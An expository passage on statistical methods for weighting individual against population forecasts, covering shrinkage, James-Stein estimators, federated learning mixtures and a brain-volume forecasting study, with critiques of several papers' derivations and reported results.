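Restricting the weight to the range 0 to 1 is a cruder way of limiting its variance. Zou and colleagues compared the usual restrictions in their 2025 paper by splitting the expected squared error into irreducible noise, squared bias and variance. Tighter restrictions generally lower the variance and raise the bias. If the weights only have to add up to one, they can be arbitrarily large, and Zou and colleagues find no upper limit on the expected error. Requiring each weight to lie between 0 and 1 gives a finite limit, which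 is lower if the weights must also add up to one. These are worst-case limits, so the restriction with the lowest limit may not be the most accurate on a particular data set.

In the running example with 7 past errors, replacing negative estimates with 0 reduces the extra error from estimating the weight by about a quarter, if the estimates are roughly normally distributed.

A weight restricted to between 0 and 1 needs a different confidence interval. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, assumes that the estimate can fall on either side of the truth. If the best weight is 0, a restricted estimate can only be too high. Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, instead test each possible weight in turn. A weight strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best one only if the error curve is flat there, so their method rejects it if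 the estimated slope differs significantly from zero. At a weight of 0, the curve may also rise to the right, so the method rejects 0 only if the estimated slope is significantly negative. The confidence set contains every weight that is not rejected. With two forecasts, the test at each weight uses the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

In the four-date example from the derivation, the estimated weight was 0.786. With those four dates, this test rejects no weight between 0 and 1, so the 95% set is the whole range. The method's theory requires large samples, so this result is only an illustration, but it gives a fair idea of how little one can learn about the weight from four errors.

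Canen and Song tested their method on simulated data for synthetic control, a technique that builds a comparison for one group from a weighted average of others. With 100 to 1,000 people per group, the 95% confidence sets contained the true weights in 94.5% to 96.1% of simulations when all the weights were positive, and in 95.3% to 99.7% when they were at the edge of the permitted range. These simulations do not show how the method performs on a handful of forecast errors.

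A weight can be worth using before it is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the running example, it would take about 26 past errors to rule out 0 at the 95% level with an estimate of 0.234, but estimating the weight starts to improve accuracy after about 10. A forecaster who waits for significance loses some accuracy in between.

### Weights built from one person's history

For very short records, Giacomini and colleagues propose a weight formula that does not rely on least squares. It uses only the person's own record and the population average, mu, and is meant to address the "tyranny of the majority", the large errors that a common weight causes for unusual people.

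Their June 2026 version starts from the model in which each person has a constant true mean. Let q be the squared distance between that mean and mu, divided by the variance of the person's average over T observations. In units of that variance, and leaving out irreducible noise, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of

(1 − alpha)² + q × alpha².

The best weight is 1/(1 + q), which gives an error of q/(1 + q). Since q is unknown, Giacomini and colleagues use minimax regret: they choose the weight that minimizes the largest possible regret, where regret is the error at the chosen weight minus the error at the best weight.

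Suppose q could be anything from 0 to some upper limit Q. Regret is a convex function of q, so it is largest at one end of the range. If q is 0, the regret is (1 − alpha)², which is large when alpha is small. If q is Q, it is large when alpha is large. The best compromise makes the two equal, which gives

alpha = 1 / √(1 + Q).

If Q is 8, alpha is 0.33. A forecaster who knew that q really was 8 would use 0.11. The formula gives the population forecast three times that weight because the person may still be typical.

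Q also has to come from the record. Giacomini and colleagues divide the largest squared distance between any observation and mu by an estimate of the variance of the person's average:

Q = largest (y_t − mu)² / [sum of (y_t − y_{t+1})² / (2 × T × (T − 1))].

The denominator uses changes between neighbouring observations because the true mean cancels out of them and only noise remains. For example, suppose mu is 2 and a person's record is 3, 5, 4, 6. The largest squared distance is 16 and the denominator is 0.375, so Q is 42.7, alpha is 0.15 and the forecast is 4.1. For a second person with the record 3, 1, 4, 2, Q is 5.6, alpha is 0.39 and the forecast is 2.3. The population forecast gets more weight for the second person because their observations fall on both sides of the population average and change more from one to the next.

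Alpha is never near 1, even for someone who is exactly average. Neighbouring observations cannot differ by more than twice the largest distance from mu, so Q is at least T/2. This limits alpha to 0.71 with two observations and 0.58 with four. The formula therefore does relatively badly when people hardly differ from one another.

### How the individual weights performed

Giacomini and colleagues prove that a combination's maximum regret is no larger than that of either forecast alone, over a range of cases around the point where the two are equally accurate. Their proof assumes that the weight and the subject forecast use separate data, and that the weight on the population forecast does not tend to be larger for people further from the average. The result also holds for any constant weight between 0 and 1, so it supports averaging in general more than it supports this formula. In a simulation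 of that setting, the maximum regret was about 1 for the subject forecast, 1.4 for the population forecast and 0.27 for the combination with individual weights.

They then compared several ways of setting the weight from a record of two observations, which were also used to make the forecast. The minimax formula did best over most of the range. A plug-in version of the best weight, which estimates the two variances and puts them into the credibility formula, did better only when people were nearly identical.

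Inverse-error weights calculated from residuals came a close second. Despite the warning about residuals, they did much better than weights calculated from a forecast made in advance, except when people were nearly identical. With two observations, a forecast made in advance gives only one error for each method, and the ratio of two single squared errors is extremely erratic. Residuals are biased towards the subject forecast, because the squared residuals around the subject's own average can never total more than those around mu, so the population weight can't exceed 0.5. But this bias does less harm than the noise in that ratio. Least squares would have given the population forecast a weight of zero from the same residuals.

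Whether the individual weights did better than a James-Stein method, which estimates one common weight from everybody's data, depended on how people's true means were distributed. When the true means followed a normal distribution, the individual weights had a higher mean squared error, by 0.019 or 0.025 depending on the spread. When more people had extreme true means, the individual weights had a lower error, by 0.005 in one design and 0.027 in another. All these differences are small compared with the noise variance, which was 1 in every simulation.

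Two tests used real data. The first used an experiment in which researchers sent pairs of fictitious job applications with male and female names to large US employers, in five waves. Giacomini and colleagues forecast the difference between the male and female contact rates at 72 firms in the fourth and fifth waves. In the second test, they forecast men's earnings one year ahead from two years of data, after removing the effects of education, age, race and calendar year. The table gives mean squared errors.

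| Data | Subject forecast | Population forecast | Common weight (James-Stein) | Individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact gaps, 72 firms | 0.00297 | 0.00336 | 0.00312 | 0.00294 |
| Earnings, 164 workers observed for 26 years | 0.075 | 0.211 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Earnings, about 790 workers observed for 13 years | 0.069 | 0.220 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| Earnings, about 4,000 to 8,000 workers per window | 0.117 | 0.265 | 0.110 | 0.108 |

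The individual weights had the lowest error in every row. For earnings, they improved on the subject forecast by 3% to 8% and on the common weight by 1% to 3%. For the firms, they beat the subject forecast by only 1%, which could easily be chance with 72 firms and two waves. An empirical Bayes method by Bradley Efron scored 0.00314 on the firms, but Giacomini and colleagues left it out of the earnings test because its results depended heavily on two settings that took a lot of effort to tune.

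### What own-record weights give up

The formula doesn't use other people's records to estimate how noisy such records usually are. With two observations, it estimates the noise from the single difference between them. Suppose mu is 4. A record of 6 and 8 gives the population forecast a weight of 0.24, while a record of 6 and 6.1 gives it 0.02. If everyone's data are equally noisy, the second person's observations are close together by luck, and the near-zero weight is too low. Using a variance estimated from hundreds of people would prevent this error.

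Noise can also produce an extreme record, and shrinkage should correct for that noise. But the formula treats distance from the average as evidence that the person is different, and so shrinks less. To derive it, Giacomini and colleagues set to zero a term that links the person's true distance from the average to the noise in the record. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail for an outlier with a very noisy record, so the formula is least reliable for some of the unusual people it is meant to protect from too much shrinkage.

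It also applies only to a constant mean, or to what remains after removing the effects of predictors that affect everyone the same way. A patient with her own rate of decline does not fit that model. Inverse-error weights extend to such cases, but her four scans provide only two errors from forecasts made in advance, and own-record weights failed in the brain-scan study. The main alternative is to learn the weight from many subjects at once, which gives a much larger n but brings back some of the majority's influence.

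## Using other subjects to set the weight

A patient with four scans supplies only two errors from forecasts made in advance, but 200 such patients supply 400. A forecaster who gives every patient the same weight can estimate it from all 400 errors. The formula is still sum(r × d)/sum(d²), but the sums now run over patients as well as dates.

If subjects' errors are independent, using N subjects with n errors each reduces the error added by estimating the weight from about v/n to about v/(N × n). In the running example, where the mean squared errors were 4 and 9, an estimated weight needed about 7 past errors to beat the subject forecast, or 38 when the outcome contained noise with a variance of 16. With two errors per patient, four patients would be enough without the noise and 19 would be enough with it. With 200 patients, the added error would be about 0.05 even with the noise, against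 a possible gain of 0.51.

Pooling also reduces the bias from using early forecasts. With many subjects, the forecaster can keep only the latest error from each, so every error comes from a record almost as long as the current one.

When subjects' errors move together, as they do when house prices fall nationwide, they contain less information than the same number of independent errors. Suppose the products d × e, which determine the error in the estimated weight, have a correlation of 0.1 between any two cities on the same date. Forecasts for 362 cities on one date are then worth slightly less than 10 independent ones, and adding more cities would never raise that figure above 10.

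### What a common weight costs

Suppose ten subjects each have a subject forecast with an estimation variance of 1. The population forecast is exactly right for nine of them and wrong by 5 for the tenth. If we ignore irreducible noise, the best weight on the population forecast is 1 for each of the nine and 0.04 for the tenth. The best common weight is 0.29. It lowers the total expected squared error from 10 to 7.1, but raises the tenth subject's from 1 to 2.6. Each of the other nine has an expected squared error of 0.51, which would be zero with a weight of 1.

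The best common weight is the average of the subjects' own best weights, weighted by each subject's expected squared gap. The tenth subject has 26 of the 35 units of squared gap, so including it sharply lowers the weight for everyone else, but the weight is still too high for the tenth subject.

The same drawback appears in real data. When Pesaran and colleagues forecast 187 consumer price series, a common weight gave significantly better forecasts than the subject models for 56 series and significantly worse ones for 23. Weights tailored to each series and date did significantly better for 137 and significantly worse for none. A forecaster can also estimate a separate common weight for each known group, such as an industry or a state, if the group has enough members.

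### The plug-in method

Pesaran and colleagues set their common weight by estimating the three quantities in their formula for alpha*, without using past forecast errors. Delta is the error from ignoring differences between subjects, h is the forecast error due to estimation error, and psi measures how far these two sources of error shift the forecasts in the same direction.

To calculate Delta, they subtract each subject's estimated coefficients from the pooled ones, multiply the differences by the predictor values at the forecast date, then square the result and average it over subjects.

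To estimate h, they divide each subject's sum of squared regression residuals by the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, because the residuals understate the noise. They multiply the resulting variance estimate by w′Q⁻¹w, which is larger when the predictor values at the forecast date are unusual, and average the products over subjects. A straight line through four scans leaves only two degrees of freedom, so with normal noise, the standard deviation of one patient's variance estimate is as large as the variance itself. If 200 patients have the same noise variance, the standard deviation of their average estimate is only 7% of that variance.

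Pesaran and colleagues estimate psi from the bias in each subject's coefficients, which they find by splitting the subject's record in half. They can't use the residuals, because least squares makes residuals uncorrelated with the predictors in the record, so the estimate would be exactly zero. Suppose a household's true coefficient on last month's heating bill is 0.80, but estimates from 40 months average 0.72. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the record, so estimates from 20 months average about 0.64. Subtracting the full-record estimate from the average of the two half-record estimates gives −0.08, which is the bias in the full-record estimate. To get psi, they calculate how much this bias moves the subject forecast, multiply that by the estimated error from using common coefficients, average over subjects and multiply by T.

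| Quantity | Source of the estimate | Subjects needed | Observations needed per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Differences between pooled and individual coefficients | Many, to average out noise | More than the number of coefficients, but the estimate is too high in short records |
| h | Residual variances | Many, to average out noise | More than the number of coefficients, and a long record if predictors include past outcomes |
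| psi | Coefficients from each half of the record | Many, because each subject's estimated bias is very noisy | At least twice the number of coefficients, and enough for the bias to shrink in proportion to 1/T |

If the predictors are strictly exogenous, as time is for the patient, psi is zero and the forecaster can skip the last row. In general, the theory requires both the number of subjects and the length of their records to grow, although the records can grow much more slowly. In one of Pesaran and colleagues' simulations with 20 observations per subject, the combined forecast's mean squared error was 0.913 of the subject forecast's with 100 subjects and 0.909 with 1,000, so the length of the records was the main limit beyond 100 subjects.

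### Estimation error counted twice

The estimate of Delta includes estimation error as well as real differences between subjects. Suppose all subjects have the same true mean, the noise variance is 4 and each record has four observations. The subjects' averages still have a variance of 1 around the population average, so the estimate of Delta is about 1 even though the true value is 0.

The pooled and individual coefficients are applied to the same predictor values, so the estimate of Delta is simply the average squared gap between the two forecasts. That average estimates Delta + h/T − 2 × psi/T, which is already the whole denominator of the weight. Putting it in place of Delta adds h/T a second time. When psi is zero and there are many subjects, the plug-in weight is therefore

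(h/T) / (Delta + 2 × h/T) = alpha* / (1 + alpha*).

| Best weight (alpha*) | Plug-in weight | Share of the possible gain over the subject forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 75% |

The mistake always moves the weight toward the subject forecast. It does little harm when subjects differ widely, and it never loses more than a quarter of the possible gain. But it prevents the method from pooling fully when subjects are identical. Pesaran and colleagues state that, with strictly exogenous predictors, their estimate of Delta becomes exact as the number of subjects grows, even if the records are short. This is inconsistent with their own expansion, which contains the extra h/T term that shrinks only as records lengthen.

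The remedy is to divide h/T by the average squared gap and cap the result at 1. Pesaran and colleagues' individual weights and empirical Bayes forecasts have a similar fault, because they use the spread of the individual estimates to measure how much coefficients vary between subjects, without subtracting estimation error.

Their simulations are consistent with this bias. With 20 observations and the same parameters for every subject, weights based on the true parameters would have lowered the combined forecast's relative error from 0.906 to 0.856. When parameters differed between subjects, they would have lowered it by only about 0.005.

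### The James-Stein guarantee

The corrected plug-in weight is close to the one that James and Stein studied. Suppose there are m subject forecasts, each normally distributed around its subject's true mean with variance V, and m population forecasts to move them toward. The James-Stein weight is

alpha = (m − 2) × V / sum(d²),

where the sum runs over the m subjects. The corrected plug-in weight has m in place of m − 2. With three or more subjects, the James-Stein weight gives a lower total expected squared error than the subject forecasts, whatever the true means are.

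The proof works for any weight of the form c × V/sum(d²). Moving the forecasts changes their total squared error by −2 × alpha times the sum of each subject forecast's error multiplied by its distance from the population forecast, plus alpha² × sum(d²). The errors are unknown, but a result called Stein's lemma replaces the expected product of a normal error and a smooth function with V times the function's expected slope. The total expected squared error is then

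m × V − c × (2 × (m − 2) − c) × V² × E[1/sum(d²)].

This is below m × V whenever c lies between 0 and 2 × (m − 2), and it is lowest at c = m − 2. With one or two subjects, no positive c satisfies the condition.

If all the population forecasts are exactly right, the total falls from m × V to 2 × V, an 80% reduction with ten subjects. If each true mean is three standard errors from its population forecast, the reduction with ten subjects is about 7%. Large gaps make the weight small, so the method helps little when the population forecasts are poor.

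The guarantee covers only the total error, so an individual patient's forecast can get worse. For the ten subjects in the earlier example, the James-Stein weight lowers the total from 10 to about 8.0, and using it doesn't require knowing how wrong the population forecast is. The nine typical subjects' errors fall to about 0.59 each, but the tenth's rises to about 2.7. The tenth subject's error is larger than with the best fixed common weight because noise that brings that subject's forecast closer to the population forecast also increases the weight, which adds to the error.

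It also assumes normal, independent errors with a known, equal variance, and population forecasts that don't depend on the subjects' errors. *James-Stein Type Estimators in Large Samples* (Kim and White, 2000) relaxes the last condition. In large samples, three or more dimensions are still enough if the estimate being moved and the estimate it moves toward are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, five are enough, with a suitably adjusted weight. The gain disappears when the gap between the two estimates is uncorrelated with the error in the estimate being moved, as in the earlier example where the population forecast repeated one of the patient's scans.

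Kou and Yang (2017), in *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation in Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Linear Models*, deal with unequal variances, which arise when some subjects have longer records. Subject i gets the credibility weight alpha_i = V_i/(V_i + tau²), and the forecaster chooses the value of tau² that minimises

sum(V_i − 2 × alpha_i × V_i + alpha_i² × d_i²).

This estimate of the total squared error is unbiased for any fixed weights and uses only known variances and observed gaps. As the number of subjects grows, no other choice of tau² does better, while the usual empirical Bayes estimates of tau² can do worse. The result doesn't require normal errors, but the variances must be known. If all the variances are equal, the method gives the corrected plug-in weight.

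### Several coefficients instead of several subjects

James and Stein's theorem requires several quantities, which can also be the coefficients of one subject's regression. Chen, Owen and Shi (2015) developed a method for this case in *Data enriched linear regression*, after working on a problem at Google. The company had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and a potentially much larger panel of volunteers, and it wanted predictions for the population from which the small panel was sampled.

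Their method fits one regression to each data set and penalises differences between the two regressions' predictions. With no penalty the fits are separate, and with an infinite penalty the method pools the data completely. A simpler version takes a weighted average of the two fits. Let V be the estimation variance of the small sample's predictions, averaged over its own observations, and V_B the corresponding figure for the large sample. If G is the average squared gap between the two sets of predictions, the plug-in weight on the large sample is

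alpha = V / (G + V + V_B).

G already includes both kinds of estimation error, so this formula counts them twice, as Pesaran and colleagues' formula does. Chen and colleagues recognise the bias and offer V/G as a correction, capped at full pooling.

The uncorrected weight provably gives a lower expected squared prediction error than the small sample alone, however biased the large sample is. The proof requires normal noise, at least five regression coefficients (including the intercept), and at least 10 error degrees of freedom, and therefore at least 15 observations. It also covers V/(G + V), but not the fully corrected weight.

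The threshold of five coefficients follows from the James-Stein calculation. The plug-in weight corresponds to c = m, where m is now the number of coefficients, and m is less than 2 × (m − 2) only when m is greater than 4. The degrees of freedom matter because the noise variance has to be estimated. A regression with more coefficients needs fewer degrees of freedom, and one with ten coefficients needs only four.

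The next table gives results from Chen and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 observations in the small sample, 10,000 in the large one, and no bias. Each figure is the squared prediction error divided by the error with the best possible penalty.

| Method | 2 coefficients | 5 coefficients | 10 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample only | 4.13 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| James-Stein | 4.13 | 2.27 | 2.42 |
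| Single plug-in weight | 1.91 | 2.12 | 2.43 |
| Penalty, plug-in | 2.17 | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| Penalty, corrected plug-in | 1.76 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Full pooling | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Full pooling did best because there was no bias, but its error grows without limit as the bias increases. With ten coefficients, correcting the plug-in estimate removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. When the bias was large, the methods that adapt to the data all performed about as well as the small sample alone, so relying more on the large sample added little error.

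In simulations with a single mean, where the guarantee does not apply, Chen and colleagues also tried pooling the samples unless they differed significantly at the 5% level. Among the methods that adapt to the data, this common practice had the highest worst-case error and the uncorrected plug-in weight had the lowest.

The guarantee for five coefficients again holds only on average, this time over predictor values like those in the subject's record. The forecast for one particular date, such as that of a patient's next scan, may not improve.

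### Weights learned during training

Machine-learning researchers have also adjusted the weight while training the models. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020) did this in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning* for devices that train a shared model without sharing their data. Each device has a copy of the global model's parameters, its own local parameters and a mixture of the two. It updates the global and local parameters on its own data, then sends only the global ones to a server, which averages them across devices. Mixing parameters is the same as averaging forecasts for a linear model, but not for a neural network.

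The device trains its local parameters to make the mixture accurate, so the local model is not a separate forecast for the subject. At any fixed weight below 1 on the global model, unrestricted local parameters could cancel out the global model. Training until the mixture had the lowest possible error on the device's own data would then produce an ordinary local fit. The global model therefore has a lasting influence only if training stops earlier or something else restricts the local parameters.

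At each round, the device also moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers its training error. For squared error and two fixed forecasts, the step is

new alpha = alpha + 2 × step size × sum((y − c) × d).

The weight on the population forecast rises if the combined forecast's remaining errors tend to have the same sign as the gap. In the four-date example from the derivation, the first step, with a step size of 0.01, moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.58. The weight stops changing when the sum of each remaining error times its gap reaches zero, at the least-squares weight of 0.786.

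Deng and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the mixture's expected error on new data from the same device. With alpha as the weight on the global model, it has the form

2 × alpha² × P + 2 × (1 − alpha)² × S.

P includes the global model's training error, the difference between the device's data and the average device's, and a term that shrinks as total data grows. S includes the lowest error any local model could achieve, a term that shrinks as the device collects more data, and a measure of how flexible the model is. The bound is lowest at alpha = S/(P + S), so the global model gets more weight when the device has little data and less when its data are unusual.

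This has the same form as the shortcut M_s/(M_s + M_p), and it also leaves out the relationship between the two models' errors. The bound's minimum is 2 × P × S/(P + S), which is never below the smaller of P and S, so the bound alone doesn't show that mixing beats the better model. Devices can't calculate the formula because they don't know how far their data differ from the average, so Deng and colleagues adjust the weight during training.

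Tests of the method used photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST). Each of 100 simulated devices received images from only two of the ten classes.

| Weight on the global model | Training loss, photographs | Validation accuracy, photographs | Validation accuracy, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.154 | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.113 | 88.7% | 98.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.103 | 89.0% | 97.9% |
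| Learned | 0.101 | 88.9% | 98.1% |
| Global model only | 1.789 | 32.5% | 93.8% |
| Global model, fine-tuned on each device | 0.369 | 83.2% | 97.8% |

Mixing helped a great deal with the photographs, but learning the weight did not clearly improve on fixing it. The learned weight had the lowest training loss on the photographs but not the highest validation accuracy. This is a risk when a device chooses the weight using the same data that trained its local model.

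Here, other devices' data help train the global model, but each device still learns its weight from its own record. For the brain scans, Tassopoulou and colleagues instead used many patients' records to learn a function that sets the weight for a new patient.

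## A test on brain-scan forecasts

Tassopoulou and colleagues trained the population model on 1,600 people, used 200 to learn how to set the weight, and tested the combined forecasts on 440. These groups add up to 2,240 people, but the data cover only 2,200, and they do not explain the difference. If 40 people belong to two groups, the results could be slightly too favourable. The researchers built a separate system for each of seven brain regions: the left and right hippocampus, the left and right amygdala, and the right thalamus, parahippocampal gyrus and lateral ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity that grows as the tissue around it shrinks).

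### How the models make their forecasts

A Gaussian process forecasts a volume as a weighted sum of recorded volumes, giving the most weight to readings whose inputs resemble those at the forecast date. The length scale determines how quickly this resemblance fades as inputs move apart. The signal variance determines how far the curve can move from its preset mean of zero, and the noise variance determines how much of the variation in readings counts as measurement error. The researchers choose the values of these three settings that make the observed data most probable.

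Suppose a patient has one scan, the signal variance is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The forecast for the date of the scan is 80% of the reading, with a variance of 0.2. One length scale away, it is 49% of the reading, with a variance of 0.71. Far from the scan, the forecast is zero and the variance is 1. The subject forecast therefore already shrinks somewhat, but toward a fixed value rather than one predicted from the patient's first visit.

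The researchers started the subject model from the population model's settings, then refit those settings to the patient's scans. Subject forecasts were much less accurate without the population model's neural network. The researchers tried adding the patient's scans to the population data instead of averaging two forecasts, but those forecasts returned to the population trend at later dates. The combined forecast had the lowest average error of these versions over three regions.

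### Learning the weight from held-out people

The population model's training data excluded the 200 people in the weight-fitting group, since the model would otherwise have looked too accurate for them. For each person, the researchers fit the subject model to the first few scans, then added the later scans one at a time, refitting the model each time. After each fit, they found, in hindsight, the weight between 0 and 1 that minimised the total squared error over all the person's visits. This is the study's oracle weight.

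The researchers then train a regression to predict the hindsight weight from five numbers available in advance: the two forecasts, their variances, and the time from the first visit to the latest scan. They use XGBoost, which sums many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous trees. A tree might, for example, lower the weight on the population forecast if the latest scan came more than four years after the first visit and the two forecasts are far apart. In tests on people left out of the fitting, the regression explained 68% to 83% of the variation in hindsight weights, depending on the region, and its average error was 0.10 to 0.14.

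The regression is fitted to predict the weight accurately, which is not quite the same as forecasting the volume accurately. When a person's two forecasts nearly agree, an error in the weight barely changes the combined forecast, but these people have the most erratic hindsight weights. Weighting each person by sum(d²) when fitting the trees would bring the two goals closer together.

### How the weights compared

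Tassopoulou and colleagues compared the learned weight with the best constant for each region and with a weight fitted to the patient's own record. The table gives mean absolute errors for the six regions with published results. The errors appear to be in standardised units rather than cubic centimetres.

| Region | Own-record weight | Best constant | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hippocampus | 0.308 | 0.257 | 0.243 |
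| Left hippocampus | 0.314 | 0.274 | 0.258 |
| Right lateral ventricle | 0.156 | 0.143 | 0.131 |
| Right thalamus | 0.308 | 0.241 | 0.219 |
| Right amygdala | 0.418 | 0.349 | 0.312 |
| Right parahippocampal gyrus | 0.487 | 0.423 | 0.389 |

The learned weight had the lowest error in every region, 16% to 29% below that of the own-record weight and 5% to 11% below that of the constant. In the right hippocampus, the constant alone achieved nearly four fifths of the learned weight's improvement over the own-record weight.

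The researchers attribute the poor results of own-record weights to noise in a short record. A second cause is that they calculated the weights from the same scans they used to fit the subject model, which biases the weights toward the subject forecast.

The best constant was 0.5 for the right hippocampus, 0.3 for the lateral ventricle and 0.7 for the thalamus. The researchers take this spread as evidence against a single weight for everyone, but it shows only that each region needs its own constant. The evidence for varying the weight between patients is the further 5% to 11% improvement from learning it. The researchers do not say how they chose the constants. If they picked the values that worked best on the test group, the comparison favored the constants, and the true benefit of learning the weight is larger.

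The researchers did not compare their learned function with a formula based only on the number of scans, such as k/(T + k). Such a formula might provide much of the same benefit, since the length of the record was the most influential input when they analysed the learned function for one of their outcomes. It would have only one number to estimate for each region, and doctors could check it by hand.

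The precision of the results is also hard to judge. For the right hippocampus, one table gives margins of error of 0.007 for the constant and 0.003 for the learned weight, while another table, using the same label, gives 0.209 and 0.191. If the larger figures are standard deviations, the smaller ones imply that the learned weight was tested on at least about three times as many forecasts as the constant. The two averages may therefore cover different visits.

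The hindsight weights minimise squared error, but the study reports absolute error, which counts a miss of 0.4 as only twice as bad as a miss of 0.2. The weight that minimises total absolute error is a weighted median of the ratios r/d, with each date counting in proportion to the size of its gap. In the four-date example from the derivation, that weight is 0.67. The least-squares weight is 0.79, and using it raises the total absolute error by about 4%. A similar mismatch could have made the learned weights less accurate on the reported measure. The percentage gains in the table are reductions in absolute error, not squared error.

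### Why the weights fall with more visits

The learned weight on the population forecast generally fell as the number of scans per patient rose from four to seven. When the two forecasts were far apart, the correlation between the length of the record and the learned weight ranged from −0.38 for the right hippocampus to −0.56 for the thalamus. But some patients' weights stayed close to 1. Tassopoulou and colleagues note that brain volume changes slowly, so early follow-up scans may differ from the first by little more than noise.

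Falling weights are what the credibility formula predicts, but part of the fall comes from how the researchers calculated the hindsight weights. Their sum covers every visit from the first onward, including those used to fit the subject model. Suppose the subject model's curve passes exactly through the fitted scans. The subject residual r is then zero at those visits, so they add nothing to sum(r × d), but they still add to sum(d²). The result is

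hindsight weight = best weight for later visits × (squared gaps at later visits / squared gaps at all visits).

If a person has seven equally spaced visits and the best weight for later visits is always 0.6, the hindsight weight still falls by two thirds, from 0.26 after four scans to 0.09 after six. The real effect is in the same direction but is weaker because a Gaussian process allows for noise and doesn't pass exactly through its data.

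The researchers fitted the weights to past visits as well as later ones because they also use the combined curve to smooth old readings. For forecasting alone, later visits would be the better target, and weights fitted only to them might have done even better. The accuracy results still support the learned weights, because the researchers measured errors on visits that the subject model had not seen.

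The researchers also forecast SPARE-AD, a score for Alzheimer's-like patterns in the brain, and more scans did not always lower the error. The mean absolute error was 0.227 with one scan, when the system uses only the population forecast, and 0.233 with two. It fell to 0.219 with three scans, 0.153 with four and 0.148 with five. The accompanying text instead reports falls of 22% from one scan to two and 16% from two to three, but the table's figures give a 3% rise and then a 6% fall. The rise is within the reported margins of error, so a second scan seems to have made no clear difference.

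The large drop at the fourth scan may not come entirely from better personalisation. People with four or more scans are a selected group, and after each extra scan the visits left to forecast are usually closer in time. Forecasting the same visit for the same people, using one more scan each time, would be a fairer comparison.

### Results in other studies

Tassopoulou and colleagues then applied the system, without retraining its population model or weight function, to three other studies.

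| Study | People | Average age | Average time between visits | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBL | 82 | 75 | 24 months | 0.197 |
| OASIS | 559 | 68 | 32 months | 0.259 |
| PreventAD | 271 | 65 | 10 months | 0.139 |

The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of the competing models in all three, and the weights again fell as visits accumulated. PreventAD was the easiest case, with younger and healthier people and shorter intervals. In the original test group, one competitor, a linear mixed model, had an error 178% higher than the combined forecast's for people who already had Alzheimer's disease, but only 30% higher for healthy people. The researchers attribute this to the model's use of straight lines, which cannot follow an accelerating decline.

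These results support the system as a whole, but the external tests did not compare different ways of setting the weight. All the data came from one research consortium, which had adjusted the volumes to remove differences between sites. A hospital with its own scanner would need to make a similar adjustment before relying on these error rates.

### The variance of the combined forecast

Doctors also need to know how uncertain a forecast is. Write v_p and v_s for the variances of the two forecasts' errors. The combined error is alpha times the population forecast's error plus (1 − alpha) times the subject forecast's, so its variance is

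v_c = alpha² × v_p + (1 − alpha)² × v_s + 2 × alpha × (1 − alpha) × covariance of the errors.

The formula in the main text omits the last term, even though the errors have correlations of 0.14 to 0.39. The written algorithm also mistakenly multiplies v_p by alpha instead of alpha². This may be only a misprint, but with equal variances and a weight of one half, it would make the variance 50% larger than the main text's formula gives.

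Tassopoulou and colleagues drew intervals of two standard deviations on each side of the forecast. If the errors were normal and the variances correct, about 95% of observed volumes would fall inside these intervals.

| Region | Coverage, own-record weight | Coverage, best constant | Coverage, learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hippocampus | 48% | 81% | 80% |
| Left hippocampus | 49% | 81% | 79% |
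| Right lateral ventricle | 62% | 85% | 86% |
| Right thalamus | 51% | 93% | 85% |
| Right amygdala | 50% | 74% | 76% |
| Right parahippocampal gyrus | 46% | 58% | 75% |

The learned weight clearly improved on own-record weights. Compared with the constants, however, it raised coverage in three regions and lowered it in the other three. In the thalamus, it made the forecasts 9% more accurate but the intervals less reliable.

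Adding the covariance would help only a little. With an error correlation of 0.39, it widens an interval by at most 18%, whatever the weight and the two variances are. If the errors were normal, the right hippocampus intervals would need to be about 58% wider to reach 95% coverage.

Bias probably explains some of the rest. The formula for v_c does not include the gap between the two forecasts, so it gives the same interval width whether they agree or not. Suppose the population forecast is 3.4, the subject forecast is 2.9, each has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the weight is one half. With independent errors, the combined interval runs from 3.01 to 3.29, which excludes both forecasts even though their disagreement suggests that at least one of them is badly wrong. The printed Gaussian process variance also covers only the underlying curve. If the researchers used it without adding noise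 for the new scan, the intervals would be too narrow even for an unbiased forecast.

The researchers could correct the intervals by setting their width from past errors. They would calculate combined forecasts for held-out people, find the multiple of the stated standard deviation that covers 95% of those people's volumes, and use that multiple for new patients. This would correct average coverage, though intervals for unusual patients could still be too narrow.

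### An earlier test on cognitive scores

In *Meta-Weighted Gaussian Process Experts for Personalized Forecasting of AD Cognitive Changes*, Rudovic, Utsumi and colleagues (2019) had already learned how to weight forecasts for one person from the weights that, in hindsight, would have worked best for other people. They forecast scores up to two years ahead on an 85-point test of memory, language and other abilities. Their data covered 100 people from the same Alzheimer's study, each with at least 10 visits.

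One forecast came from the person's own record. The other came from a population model already corrected using the person's past visits, so it was not a pure population forecast. A regression predicted the weight from both sets of forecasts and the person's current score. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, averaged over forecasts 6, 12, 18 and 24 months ahead.

| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
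| Current score carried forward | 4.34 |
| Subject model | 4.01 |
| Population model | 3.86 |
| Population model corrected for the person | 3.76 |
| Weights based on the models' own variances | 3.95 |
| Plain average | 3.61 |
| Learned weights | 2.65 |
| Hindsight weights | 1.58 |

The learned weights cut the error of a plain average by 27%, far more than the 5% to 11% gain over constants in the brain-scan study. This was nearly half the improvement that weights chosen in hindsight would have given. Weights based on the models' own variances did worse than a plain average, because the subject model's variance estimates tended to be too high.

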